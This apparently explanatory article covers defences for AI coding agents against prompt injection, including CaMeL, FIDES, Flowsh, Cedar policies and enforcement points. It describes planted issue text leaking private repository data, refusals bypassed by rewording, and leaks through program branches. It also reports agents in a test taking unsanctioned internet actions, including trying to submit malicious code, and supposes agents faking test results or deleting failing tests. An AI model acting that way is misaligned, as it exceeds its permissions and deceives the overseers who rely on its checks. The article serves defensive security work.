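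Reading stayed separate from writing here, since the agent changed nothing directly. It requested a comment, which the workflow allowed, and a job with the right permission posted it. A README is usually ordinary prose, so a search for access tokens would find nothing to remove. Levi writes that GitHub had guardrails against this kind of leak, but that the researchers could still get around the model's refusal by varying their wording.

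The workflow did not use GitHub's default read settings. By default, GitHub's reading tools reach the current repository and public ones. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that an agent can read other repositories only if somebody supplies a personal access token that covers them. Adding a broad token to a workflow that reads strangers' issues and posts public replies combines all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. That could fairly be called a configuration mistake, but it is easy to make because the agent remains "read-only" throughout. Once somebody had made it, the output checks gave no protection.

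The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported at the time of disclosure that GitHub had not answered questions from The Register, a technology news site, or added Noma's proposed documentation note warning about sharing keys between repositories. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, a vendor's newsletter and a weaker source, says that GitHub later updated its documentation and that Noma considers the design flaw still present.

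GitHub's researchers had described the gap before Noma published. In May 2026, GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* stated that the system labelled and tracked data from private repositories but did not yet stop it from reaching unauthorised destinations. On 2 November the same group introduced "enclaves", which its *Research & ideas* describes as a way for agents to work on different repositories while limiting what they share with each other. Enclaves address the right problem, though GitHub introduced them four months after the disclosure.

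The Next Web also reported that the flaw has no fix in code. This is true of the model's tendency to follow planted instructions, but ordinary code could prevent the leak by refusing to post publicly from any run that has read a private repository. The code would not need to understand the repository's contents or the post.

The output checks could not do this because they examined the comment's form and had no rule about its source. A sentence about next month's product launch looks the same whether the agent found it in a public announcement or a private plan. To block the sentence only when it comes from the private plan, the system has to record where the data came from while the agent works.

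Without such a record, the safest course is to limit what the agent can read or output. InfoQ reports that Noma recommends giving an agent only the permissions its task needs and limiting what it can disclose publicly. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted by InfoQ, advises companies to treat everything an agent can read in a private repository as "one well-crafted issue away from public". That seems about right for a workflow where the agent has a broad token and can post public comments. If the same agent could have returned only labels from a short list, the private file would have been nearly useless to an attacker.

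### When a trusted program runs what the agent wrote

An agent's patch is data while it sits in a pull request, but it becomes a running program when an automated build downloads the branch and runs its tests. The effect can be the same as pasting the agent's output into a shell, except that it happens later and often with more permissions than the agent had.

Some files are obvious risks because programs run them automatically. A JavaScript project's `package.json` can list scripts that run during installation, and files in a repository's workflow folder define jobs for GitHub Actions. Build scripts and test configurations are risky for the same reason. As an example of customisation, GitHub shows how a maintainer can tell the detection job to look for changes to workflow files and `package.json` scripts, so these instructions may not be active in every workflow.

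Patches also go to a language model, which can miss things. A patch lists the files it changes, so a few lines of ordinary code can compare those paths with a list and refuse the patch or send it to a particular reviewer. This is more dependable than asking a model whether a change looks suspicious. It also draws the reviewer's attention to a single altered line in a build script that is easy to miss among four hundred lines of reasonable code.

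But a list of sensitive files can never cover everything that runs. In the invoice example, the agent changes only the function that converts dates. The test suite calls that function, so whatever the agent put there runs with the permissions of the test job. Blocking every file that might run would block all code, leaving a coding agent with little it could do.

The build therefore needs isolation too. A job that tests an unreviewed branch should have no secrets or write permissions, reach only the network addresses it needs, and run on a machine that is thrown away afterwards. It also should not write to any cache that a more trusted job will later use, which is the connection the Cline incident exposed. A malicious test can then waste computing time and report a false result, but it has no credentials to steal and leaves nothing for the next job to execute.

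Isolation becomes harder once the patch is part of the product, because the release process has to build it and publish it under the project's name. A project can split this work between two jobs. One builds the package without any publishing credentials. The other holds the credentials and uploads the finished file without running it, so for this job the package is only data. This protects the credentials, but not the customers who install and run the package. For them, it matters whether someone read and understood the patch before merging it.

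Two of the outputs on GitHub's list can weaken that protection. One merges pull requests, and the other approves a workflow run that is waiting for permission to start. If a maintainer enables both, and the remaining policy gates don't require human review, an agent's patch may go from a text file to a running program without anyone reading it.

Developers who use a coding agent on their own computers face a similar delay. An agent working in a sandbox may leave a modified build script in the project folder. When the developer runs the usual build command hours later in her own terminal, outside the sandbox, the script runs with all her permissions. She can avoid this by running the first build in the sandbox too, or by denying the agent write access to build files unless the task is about them. She could instead check the list of changed files before building, which is easier but catches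 fewer problems.

Ordinary prose can also cause actions. When someone merges a pull request whose description contains a phrase such as "closes #42", GitHub closes that issue. The risk is more serious when another agent reads the text. Safe outputs can assign an issue to GitHub's Copilot coding agent or start a new agent session, and the second agent may then read what the first one wrote. A comment that the posting job handled only as a string becomes part of the second agent's prompt, and that agent may have permissions that the first one lacked.

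## Can text the agent reads be kept from choosing its actions?

A coding agent normally chooses each tool call after reading the result of the previous one, so a stranger's sentence in a bug report can influence everything the agent does afterwards. A stricter design makes the model choose its actions before it reads any untrusted text, meaning text that someone other than the user could have written. Instructions planted in that text then can't add actions. This design is poorly suited to debugging, which consists largely of deciding what to do next based on what you have just read.

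### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools, because Willison assumes it could "go rogue at any moment". A controller, which is ordinary software, passes information between them.

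Suppose a user wants a summary of her latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it in the variable `$VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model tells the controller to display `$VAR2`. The privileged model receives only the variable names, so an instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary but can't make the assistant delete anything.

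Willison allowed the privileged model to see the quarantined model's answer only if ordinary code can verify that it is one of a fixed set of categories. He still called his solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and unpleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats the protection.

It also had a flaw, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in the 2025 Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and says that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the correct steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address, and text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then takes only the actions the user wanted but sends the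 document to the wrong person. So the system must also control the data used in each action.

### How CaMeL controls the values

The same paper introduced CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. The privileged model sees the user's request and none of the untrusted data. It writes a program in a restricted version of Python that calls the tools it expects to need.
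2. Where the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model and specifies the type of the answer, such as an email address.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. These tags are the "capabilities" in the name.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy.

In Bob's case, the interpreter has a record that the address came from the meeting notes. If a policy allowed emails only to trusted recipients, the interpreter would stop at an unfamiliar address and prompt the user. A type check alone would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker's address is a valid email address.

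Willison liked that the checks use no further AI. An AI detector that catches 99% of attacks is of little use against an attacker who can keep trying until one gets through. But someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users who must approve every exception may soon approve them all.

### A bug fix as a fixed program

Suppose the bug report about invoice dates is issue 42, and a developer asks the agent to fix the bug it describes. A program in the style of CaMeL might look like this:

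```python
issue  = read_issue(42)
files  = list_files()
path   = ask_quarantined("Which file has the bug?", issue, files, type=FilePath)
source = read_file(path)
# the next sensible step depends on what source contains
patch  = ask_quarantined("Write a patch", issue, source, type=Patch)
apply_patch(patch)
run_tests()
```

The privileged model wrote the whole program from the request alone. If the issue contains an instruction to upload the project's secrets, that instruction isn't carried out, because the program has no upload step.

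The comment marks where the design starts to limit the agent. A developer who opened the file might see that the conversion function is fine and that the date is already wrong when it arrives from the database, and then check the database settings. The program has no line for that check, and the privileged model can't add one because it has no access to `source`. It could have written a branch for every possible cause in advance, but it would have had to predict those causes before the bug was identified.

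Even simpler work needs some of this foresight. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that the privileged model must write code to parse a tool's output before seeing any of it, so the experiments needed tool descriptions that specified every return format. Writing these for a calendar is a modest one-time job. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that plans needed roughly ten times as many tool calls and branches as plans for office tools, and that about half the steps were fallbacks that went unused in a given run. Debugging is probably at least as hard to plan.

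`apply_patch` poses a second difficulty because the patch derives from a stranger's text. A policy that accepts only trusted patches would refuse every fix, while one that accepts this patch lets the stranger influence code that `run_tests` then executes. A fixed list of actions gives little protection if one of them runs that code, so the tests still need to run in isolation, as they would for any unreviewed patch.

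### Results on AgentDojo

Most of these defences have published results on *AgentDojo*, a benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024). It simulates four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a bank and a travel agency. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and a set of attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases. The planted text sits where an outsider could plausibly have put it.

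Ordinary code checks the final state of the simulated accounts to decide whether the user and the attacker each got what they wanted. Using a model as the judge would be risky because the planted text might fool it too. The benchmark measures how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack without harmful side effects, and how many attacks succeed. None of the four settings involves programming.

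*SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw, the paper's own defence, completed 59. A competitor's adaptation may understate CaMeL's performance, but other reruns also found drawbacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than lighter defences, partly because it writes whole programs where an ordinary agent would write a short tool call.

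The original attacks are now too easy for a fair comparison. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a recent model with no defence resisted all the selected original cases. On newly generated cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence. CaMeL reduced that to 2.5% but completed 27.5% of the tasks. With PromptArmor, a filter that screens untrusted text before the agent reads it, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of the tasks. These percentages would fit a set of 40 cases, which would mean one successful attack against CaMeL and three against PromptArmor. Given these results, many teams would choose the filter. The argument for CaMeL depends on attackers who adapt, since they can search for wording that a filter misses but can't add a line to a program CaMeL has already written.

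### Letting the plan change under labels

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, gives the agent more freedom (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). It lets the agent choose one tool call at a time as usual, but tracks what has influenced each choice. It does this through information-flow control, which attaches a label to every piece of data and carries that label over to anything derived from it.

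A label in FIDES has two parts. The first is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and a mixture of the two is untrusted. The second is the set of people who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both:

(T, {A, B, C}) ⊔ (U, {B, C, D}) = (U, {B, C})

The conversation has a label that combines (⊔) the labels of everything in it. FIDES can then enforce two rules before a tool call. A consequential action may go ahead only if the decision to take it came from a trusted conversation, and data may be sent only to people in its set of permitted readers.

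Under these rules alone, one stranger's email would make the conversation untrusted and block most later actions. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables, as Willison's controller did, but leaves trusted results visible. The agent can also ask a quarantined model about a hidden variable and restrict the answer to yes or no. In one example, the agent learns only whether an email contains a meeting request. If it does, the agent creates the calendar event from details it never sees. Because the answer carries only one bit of untrusted information, a policy can allow the agent to act on it.

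Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model that is now old. The percentages below are tasks completed without an attack.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
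| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

FIDES gets its security from the policy checks. Without them, it lets 21 attacks through, because the agent can open a hidden variable and read it. Hiding the data recovers some of the usefulness lost to the checks, except in the travel tasks, where the agent used variables poorly. Averaged over the four settings, task completion falls from about 84% for the undefended agent to 50% for FIDES with checks. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, used the variables better and reduced the loss.

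AgentDojo scored three attacks against the full system as successes. Costa and colleagues reached their zeros by reviewing such cases by hand and discounting those where a policy had blocked the call, where the policy permitted the action, or where the planted text had only altered other text. This is reasonable for measuring whether planted text determined the agent's actions, but altered text can also do harm.

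AgentDojo is also an easier test for this design than debugging would be. The researchers classify only about 20 of its 97 tasks as requiring the agent to choose its actions from what it reads. Many of the failures in banking were tasks that tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES blocks by design. Similarly, a user who asks an agent to "fix the bug described in this issue" wants it to be guided by text that a stranger may have written, so a rule against that will interfere with the task.

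### False answers and leaks through branches

A fixed program can still take the wrong branch. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes attacks in which false content on the screen leads the quarantined model to give a wrong answer, and the program then follows a path planned for a different situation. The paper adds redundant checks of what the model perceives, but a false claim in an issue about the cause of a bug would be harder to check.

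Tracking can miss secrets too. If a program says to send an email when an account balance is high, CaMeL detects that the decision depends on the balance and blocks the email. Garby and colleagues show how a program can avoid this check. The program first sets a flag to "rich" and changes it only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL never marks the flag as secret, and a later line can send an email that depends on it. They also found a leak in the ordinary Python loop that retries failed programs. Whether a policy blocks an attempt reveals one bit about the secret, and the loop allows repeated attempts.

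*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also concludes, from a formal model, that tags that follow data but ignore the choice of branch don't protect every plan. FIDES leaves this gap open by design. Its guarantee covers direct data flows, and Costa and colleagues argue that closing the gap would forbid almost any outward call after the agent has read a secret.

Garby and colleagues instead built a small programming language in which every step carries labels, and proved its guarantees in the proof checker Lean. The guarantees allow for explicit exceptions that a reviewer can find in the code. Their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks, and it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks. This removes much of the doubt about whether the tracking works, but the tracking doesn't establish whether a bug report is true.

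### Six patterns, and the advice for coding agents

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build agents based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

- In the action-selector pattern, the model turns a request into one of a few predefined actions and never sees the results.
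- In plan-then-execute, the model fixes its list of tool calls first. Results can change what goes into a call but can't add one.
- In map-reduce, a separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as whether it is an invoice. Another step combines the answers.
- The dual-model pattern is Willison's.
- In code-then-execute, the model writes a program, as in CaMeL.
- In context minimisation, the system removes text that the model no longer needs, such as the user's original prompt, before the model writes its answer.

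The paper's case study on software engineering considers an agent that reads online documentation, installs packages and pushes code. The first design asks the user to confirm sensitive actions. This is tiresome, and a hijacked agent can get around it by adding a malicious package to the code, which the user may then install when the build fails. The second design limits the agent to trusted sources. This makes the agent much less useful, and its security depends on choosing those sources well.

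In the third design, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the safest, a quarantined model reads third-party code and documentation and converts them into a formal description of the available functions, with strict limits such as 30 characters for a function's name. The agent sees only this description. An injection is unlikely to survive the conversion, but the agent also loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. More generally, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns and building agents for particular applications, because they doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current models.

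### Bug reports without the prose

A list of functions may be enough to use a library, but a bug report is mostly prose. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tests how much of a bug report can pass through a strict format.

In their system, a quarantined agent reads the report, explores a copy of the project in an isolated container and fills in a record. The record gives the type of bug from a fixed list, the expected size of the fix, and the suspicious parts of the code as file and line numbers. It has no field for free text. A planning agent that has never seen the report uses the record and a clean copy of the project to write three possible plans. A judge that has seen the report picks one, but can return only its number. A privileged agent then writes the patch from the record and the chosen plan.

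The researchers tested this defence with GPT-5.2 on 180 issues from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real GitHub issues with tests that check each fix. The undefended agent fixed 68.3% of the issues and the defended agent fixed 45.0%, about a third fewer. They also added to each report an instruction to create an unrelated file. The undefended agent followed it in 98.9% of runs and the defended agent in none.

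Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the natural-language context the record omits. For the invoice bug, the record could include the location of the conversion function and the type of problem, but not which customers see the wrong date. They also needed considerable trial and error to find a format that worked.

The defence does not protect against false reports. A dishonest report could lead the quarantined agent to mark a working password check as faulty logic, and the planning agent might then propose to "fix" it, though the planning agent would be looking at the real code without seeing the attacker's arguments. For a project that accepts reports from anyone and runs the agent unsupervised, the protection seems worth losing a third of the fixes. A maintainer who reads every report herself may reasonably prefer the stronger agent.

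### Following labels through the shell

Coding agents do much of their work through the shell, where one command can start other programs and open files that its text doesn't mention. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends information-flow control to such commands. It runs each command in a sandbox and records which files the command opens and which servers it contacts. Flowsh then combines the labels of those files and servers into one label for the command.

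Flowsh stages the command's file changes in a temporary layer. When the command finishes, Flowsh applies the changes if the policy allows them and otherwise asks the user. It checks network requests before they leave because they can't be undone. It also stores labels with the files, so a file the agent downloaded is still untrusted days later.

Kim and colleagues ran GPT-6.2 Sol three times on each of the 89 shell tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. With nobody available to approve exceptions, the agent completed 61.8% of runs under Flowsh and 77.9% in a sandbox that allowed everything. With a perfect approver, it completed 67.8% under Flowsh, which requested approval about 0.4 times per completed task. Many of the remaining failures were on tasks that need a server or other program running in the background, which Flowsh doesn't support. Across all the tests, completed runs took 17% to 34% longer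 under Flowsh.

The attacks used a separate set of tasks involving email, documents and GitHub issues. As soon as planted text reached the model, the test gave the attacker complete control of the model's output. This is a much harsher test than AgentDojo's, because the model's own resistance cannot stop an attack. All 51 attacks succeeded in the permissive sandbox, and none of the 40 succeeded under Flowsh, again without an approver.

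The Terminal-Bench task files were labelled as trusted and public, which limits how encouraging the completion rate is for coding. The separate tasks better show what happens when strangers supply some of the text. Without an approver, the agent completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. Where a task combined untrusted text with confidential data, as when an agent reads a public bug report alongside private code, it completed 6 of 27. With a perfect approver it completed 21, so most of these tasks were possible but needed someone to make the right decision.

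Flowsh also had to let the agent edit code after reading untrusted text, or the agent could not have fixed a reported bug. The tested policy allowed such edits in the project folder, except to protected files such as Git hooks, which run automatically. An attacker could therefore still influence the source code. Flowsh would label the changed file as untrusted and restrict any later agent command that opened it. But nothing checks the label if the developer runs the program from her own terminal, outside Flowsh.

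## How does a policy decision point judge each action?

Flowsh allows or stops a command according to the labels on the data involved. A policy decision point can also use other facts, such as which agent is making the request, which branch the request would change and whether the tests have passed.

A sandbox alone can't settle such questions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to contribute malicious code to a public project. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, points out that the agents could do more than anyone had intended without escaping the sandbox. A sandbox can limit which sites a program contacts, but it has no rule about whether submitting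 code to one of them is part of the task.

### The parts of a policy system

The vocabulary comes from large organisations, where many programs have to decide who may open which record. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0* (2013) is a standard language for writing such rules. OASIS is drafting its successor, *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), which no longer depends on the XML data format. Besides the enforcement point and the decision point, the draft has a policy information point, which supplies facts that the rules need, and a policy administration point, where people create the rules.

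Suppose the agent working on the invoice bug asks to push (upload) its fix to the shared repository. The harness, which is the enforcement point, holds the tool call and describes it to the decision point in a standard form. The rules require passing tests, so the decision point also needs a result from the test service, which is the information point. Depending on the decision, the harness then either performs the push or returns an error to the agent.

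This division lets a company change a rule in one place. OASIS notes that when every program has its own security settings, changing the policy is expensive and unreliable, and getting an overall view of the policy in force is nearly impossible. Without the division, a company with three different coding agents would have to maintain the same ban in three formats.

The US standards agency NIST describes the same approach in more general terms in its *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (2014), also known as SP 800-162. A system decides whether to allow a request by checking attributes of the subject, the object, the operation and sometimes the environment against a set of rules. NIST's later guide to zero trust architecture, SP 800-207, splits the decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which (despite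 its name) doesn't write rules but opens or closes the connection according to that decision.

### Permit, deny or ask

A decision point for a coding agent is a function:

```text
decide(principal, action, resource, context) → permit | deny | ask
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the resource is the thing the action affects, and the context holds any other relevant facts. For the invoice fix, the principal is the agent, the action is a push, the resource is the branch `feature/invoice-dates`, and the context includes the test result.

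The principal can be either the agent or the developer it works for. If the agent uses the developer's identity, no rule can treat the two differently. Giving the agent a separate identity avoids this problem.

The older languages have no "ask". In the OASIS draft, the decision point returns permit, deny, "not applicable" if no rule matches, or "indeterminate" if an error prevents an answer. But a permit can come with an obligation, something the enforcement point must do as a condition of allowing the action. In the draft's example, a physician may change a medical record provided that the patient receives an email. "Ask" could be a permit with the developer's confirmation as the obligation. An enforcement point that can't fulfil an obligation has to refuse the action, so in an unattended run "ask" would become "deny".

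Default deny treats "not applicable" as a refusal. This suits agents because they try actions that nobody foresaw. If a policy omits permission for a harmless action, a task fails and somebody notices. Under default allow, a missing prohibition may go unnoticed until the agent has done damage.

Rules can also conflict. Suppose a development team permits its agent to edit any file in the repository, while the security team forbids agents to edit the release workflow. The OASIS draft offers several ways to combine such rules. If permissions override prohibitions, the security team's ban has no effect. If the first matching rule wins, the ban works only while it comes before the permission in the file, and someone who reorders the rules could disable it. If prohibitions override permissions, the security team can add a ban without reading every permission that other teams have written, and a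 new ban can never give anyone more access.

The disadvantage is that exceptions are awkward. If one trusted agent has to maintain the release workflow, a new permission won't override the ban, so someone has to rewrite the ban to exclude that agent.

### When the decision point doesn't answer

A decision point can crash, time out or lack a fact it needs. If the enforcement point then refuses the action, it fails closed. If it allows the action, it fails open. Failing open lets an attacker get a forbidden action through by crashing the decision point. An ordinary bug could also disable the protection without anyone noticing.

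*Cedar Authorization*, part of the documentation for Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, describes a check that runs before each tool call. The framework always denies the call if it can't establish who the user is or if the policy engine fails. But developers can add functions that look up the user or supply further facts, and they choose what happens when one of these functions fails. By default, the error goes back to the calling program. Developers can instead have the framework deny the call or allow it, though the documentation advises caution with allowing it.

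A badly written rule can also fail when a fact is missing. Suppose an agent may deploy software to test systems but not to production. A policy that permits everything except "production" would allow a deployment when the environment's name is missing or written as "prod". Strands Agents therefore recommends listing the permitted environments, so that the framework refuses a deployment if the name is missing or not on the list.

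If a decision point fails closed, an outage stops every agent that depends on it. This is usually tolerable for a coding agent, since the developer can wait or run the command herself. The choice is harder for an agent that restarts failed servers, because refusing a restart keeps the server down longer. Running the decision point inside the harness removes the network connection as a source of failure but puts the decision point closer to the agent.

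### From a tool call to its result

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, set out a complete algorithm for an enforcement point. It works for any program that calls tools, whether or not a language model is involved. Each call consists of the tool's name, its arguments, the context, a budget and some metadata. The enforcement point then proceeds as follows:

1. It has the decision point evaluate the call against the policies and the current state, which contains the budgets and the history of earlier calls.
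2. It logs the decision, with a reason and a hint on how to fix a refused call.
3. If the decision is to deny, it returns an error and stops.
4. If the decision requires approval, it asks for approval, and returns an error if the answer is no.
5. It applies any changes that the policy requires to the arguments, for example removing something unsafe.
6. It executes the tool with the changed arguments.
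7. It redacts the output, which means removing secrets such as access keys before the caller receives it.
8. It updates the state, logs the outcome and returns the redacted output.

Logging the decision before execution leaves a record even if the tool crashes the machine. The hint lets an agent correct a mistake, such as using a path outside the project folder, without guessing.

The order of the steps also creates problems. The reviewer approves the call in step 4, but step 5 can still change it, so the approval request should show the final version. The state changes only after a tool has run, so if a harness runs two calls at once, both could pass a limit that had room for only one. Refused calls never reach the state update, so an agent could make fifty forbidden attempts without using any of its budget. The log would record those attempts, but someone would have to check it to notice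 them.

To decide when a person should approve a call, Sigdel and Baral propose a risk score that adds weighted scores for the tool, its arguments and the context:

R = w_t · r(tool) + w_a · r(args) + w_c · r(context)

A call needs approval if R reaches a chosen threshold. In the sample log, a request to overwrite a configuration file scores 0.71 and goes to a reviewer. Because R is a sum, a low score in one part can offset a high score in another. A dangerous argument to a normally harmless tool might stay below the threshold, so the worst cases also need explicit prohibitions.

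### What stricter policies blocked

Sigdel and Baral tested the design by replaying recorded sequences of tool calls on simulated tools, with no language model. They altered 20% of the eligible calls to make them unsafe or invalid, for instance by pointing a file operation outside the project. They also simulated faults such as timeouts at three levels (none, mild and harsh). They ran every combination of five task groups, five policies, three fault levels and three random seeds, which gave 225 runs, or 45 per policy. Each policy in the table includes the measures in the rows above it.

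| Policy | Unsafe calls blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Checks on argument types | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Lists of allowed and forbidden tools | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Limits on argument values, and budgets | 59.7% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Approvals and redaction | 68.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Allowing or forbidding whole tools blocked nothing. This makes sense because a coding agent needs a tool that writes files, and whether a write is dangerous depends on the path. Limits on argument values and budgets produced most of the improvement. The further gain from approvals was not statistically significant.

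The stricter policies reduced task completion. The completion rates correspond to about 16, 6 and 3 of 45 runs, so the strictest policy prevented most of the work. A real agent might do better than a replayed script because it can read the hint and try a permitted alternative, but it might also look for a way around the rule.

The results depend heavily on the simulation. Oddly, type checks blocked nothing, even though the altered calls included arguments of the wrong type. The detector for secrets found 87.5% of those planted in tool output, but its precision was about 16.5%, so roughly five out of six of its alarms were false. An agent that constantly receives redacted test logs will have trouble debugging. The experiment is good evidence that rules have to cover arguments, but we can't infer much about a modern coding agent from its percentages.

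### A rule for pushing code

Cedar is an open-source language for authorisation rules from Amazon Web Services (AWS). It denies by default, and a `forbid` rule overrides any `permit` rule. Suppose an agent may push to feature branches once the tests pass, but no agent may ever push to `main`, the branch from which the company releases its product:

```cedar
// Rule 1
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-fixer",
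  action == Action::"push",
  resource
)
when {
  resource.name like "feature/*" &&
  context.tests_passed
};

// Rule 2
forbid (
  principal is Agent,
  action == Action::"push",
  resource == Branch::"main"
);
```

In its first request, the agent asks to push to `feature/invoice-dates`, and the tests have passed. The agent and the action match rule 1, the branch name begins with "feature/", and the test result is true. Rule 2 doesn't apply because the branch isn't `main`. One rule permits the push and none forbids it, so Cedar returns allow.

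The agent then changes the code, the tests fail, and it makes its second request, to push to the same branch. The condition in rule 1 is now false, and rule 2 still doesn't apply. No rule forbids the push, but none permits it, so Cedar denies it.

Finally, the agent fixes the tests and asks to push directly to `main`. Rule 1 doesn't apply because of the branch name, and rule 2 forbids the push. Cedar would have denied this request even without rule 2, but rule 2 would still protect `main` if somebody later added a broad permission, such as one that lets every agent push to any branch after passing tests.

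Rule 2 has no `when` condition, which makes it more robust. Cedar skips a rule if its condition causes an error, such as a reference to a missing fact. This is safe for a permission, but a skipped prohibition no longer blocks the action. Strands Agents avoids this problem by denying the call whenever evaluation produces an error.

Cedar returns only allow or deny, so the harness has to add "ask". For certain denials, it could ask the developer and, if she approves, resubmit the request with her approval in the context. A separate rule would then permit the action only if that approval is present.

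### Where the test result comes from

The agent writes the arguments of its tool calls. If the push tool had an argument called `tests_passed`, an agent that had followed a planted instruction could set it to true, and so could an overeager agent convinced that its fix works. In each request, Strands Agents puts the agent's arguments in `context.input` and facts from the surrounding program in `context.session`. A rule should read the test result only from `context.session`.

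The branch name also comes from the agent, but that is harmless as long as the enforcement point performs exactly the push it checked. If the agent names a feature branch, the code goes to that branch, whatever the agent intended. A false test result is different because it changes the decision without changing the push.

The harness should therefore run the tests somewhere the agent can't interfere, such as a disposable container, and store the result itself. It should file each result under the identifier of the exact commit (saved version of the code) that was tested. Otherwise the agent could test one version, edit a file and push another, while the policy still relied on the old result. If a commit has no result, the harness should treat its tests as failed. The agent also must not have any credential that can write to the results store.

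Even a reliable result shows only that the tests in that commit passed, and the agent may have deleted a test that failed. A project can run the test files from `main` as well as the agent's own, or require a person to approve any push that removes a test. In the invoice example, the agent could push a new test for the reported time zone without approval, but the developer would have to approve a push that deleted an existing test.

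### Where enforcement can sit

Good rules help only if the agent's actions reach the enforcement point and the agent can't change it. There are four common places to put one.

| Place | Actions it can check | Could the agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hook in the harness | All tool calls, including local edits and shell commands | Yes, if it can write to the hook's code or settings |
| Gateway in front of tool servers | Calls to tools behind the gateway | Not if it runs elsewhere, but the agent may find another route to the service |
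| Service that owns the resource | Every request to that service, from any program | Only with administrator rights |
| Broker that holds the credentials | Every request that needs one of its credentials | Not if it runs elsewhere, but the agent may find another credential |

A hook in the harness has the most information because it can use the developer's request, the files the agent has read and the full arguments of each call. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes such a harness, also named Agentao, in which the model only proposes actions and the host program authorises them. The paper doesn't claim a formal guarantee of safety. A hook checks the command that starts a test suite, which is itself difficult to judge, but not what the tests then do. It usually runs on the same machine as the agent, so its files have to be outside the folders the agent can change.

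An agent can't bypass checks made by the service that owns the resource. If GitHub blocks pushes to `main`, it blocks them from the agent's push tool, a script hidden in a test, and any other program with the same credential. But GitHub has no record of what the agent read before the push, and it can distinguish the agent from the developer only if they have separate identities.

A broker can give the agent a short-lived credential for one task, but then it has no control over how the agent uses that credential until it expires. Alternatively, the broker can keep the credential and send each request itself, which lets it check every one. The second approach is safer but requires the broker to support every operation the agent needs. GitHub's proxy for model queries in Agentic Workflows uses this approach.

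It makes sense to enforce the push rule in two places. A hook has access to the test result and can quickly refuse the push and explain why to the agent. A branch rule on GitHub still protects `main` if the agent gets around the hook. No hook could have stopped someone from publishing with Cline's stolen npm token, but the registry could have refused the package, or a broker could have kept the token out of the attacker's reach.

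### Amazon's gateway

AWS offers the gateway arrangement as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a developer creates a policy engine, stores Cedar rules in it and attaches it to a gateway. The gateway intercepts each request, and the engine evaluates it before the agent can reach the tool. The rules can depend on the user's identity and the tool's arguments, and AWS logs every decision so that a security team can review it.

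AWS emphasises that enforcement happens outside the agent's code. A planted instruction may cause the model to request a production deployment, but it can't change a rule on the gateway. The same rules apply however the agent works internally, which helps a company that runs agents from several teams.

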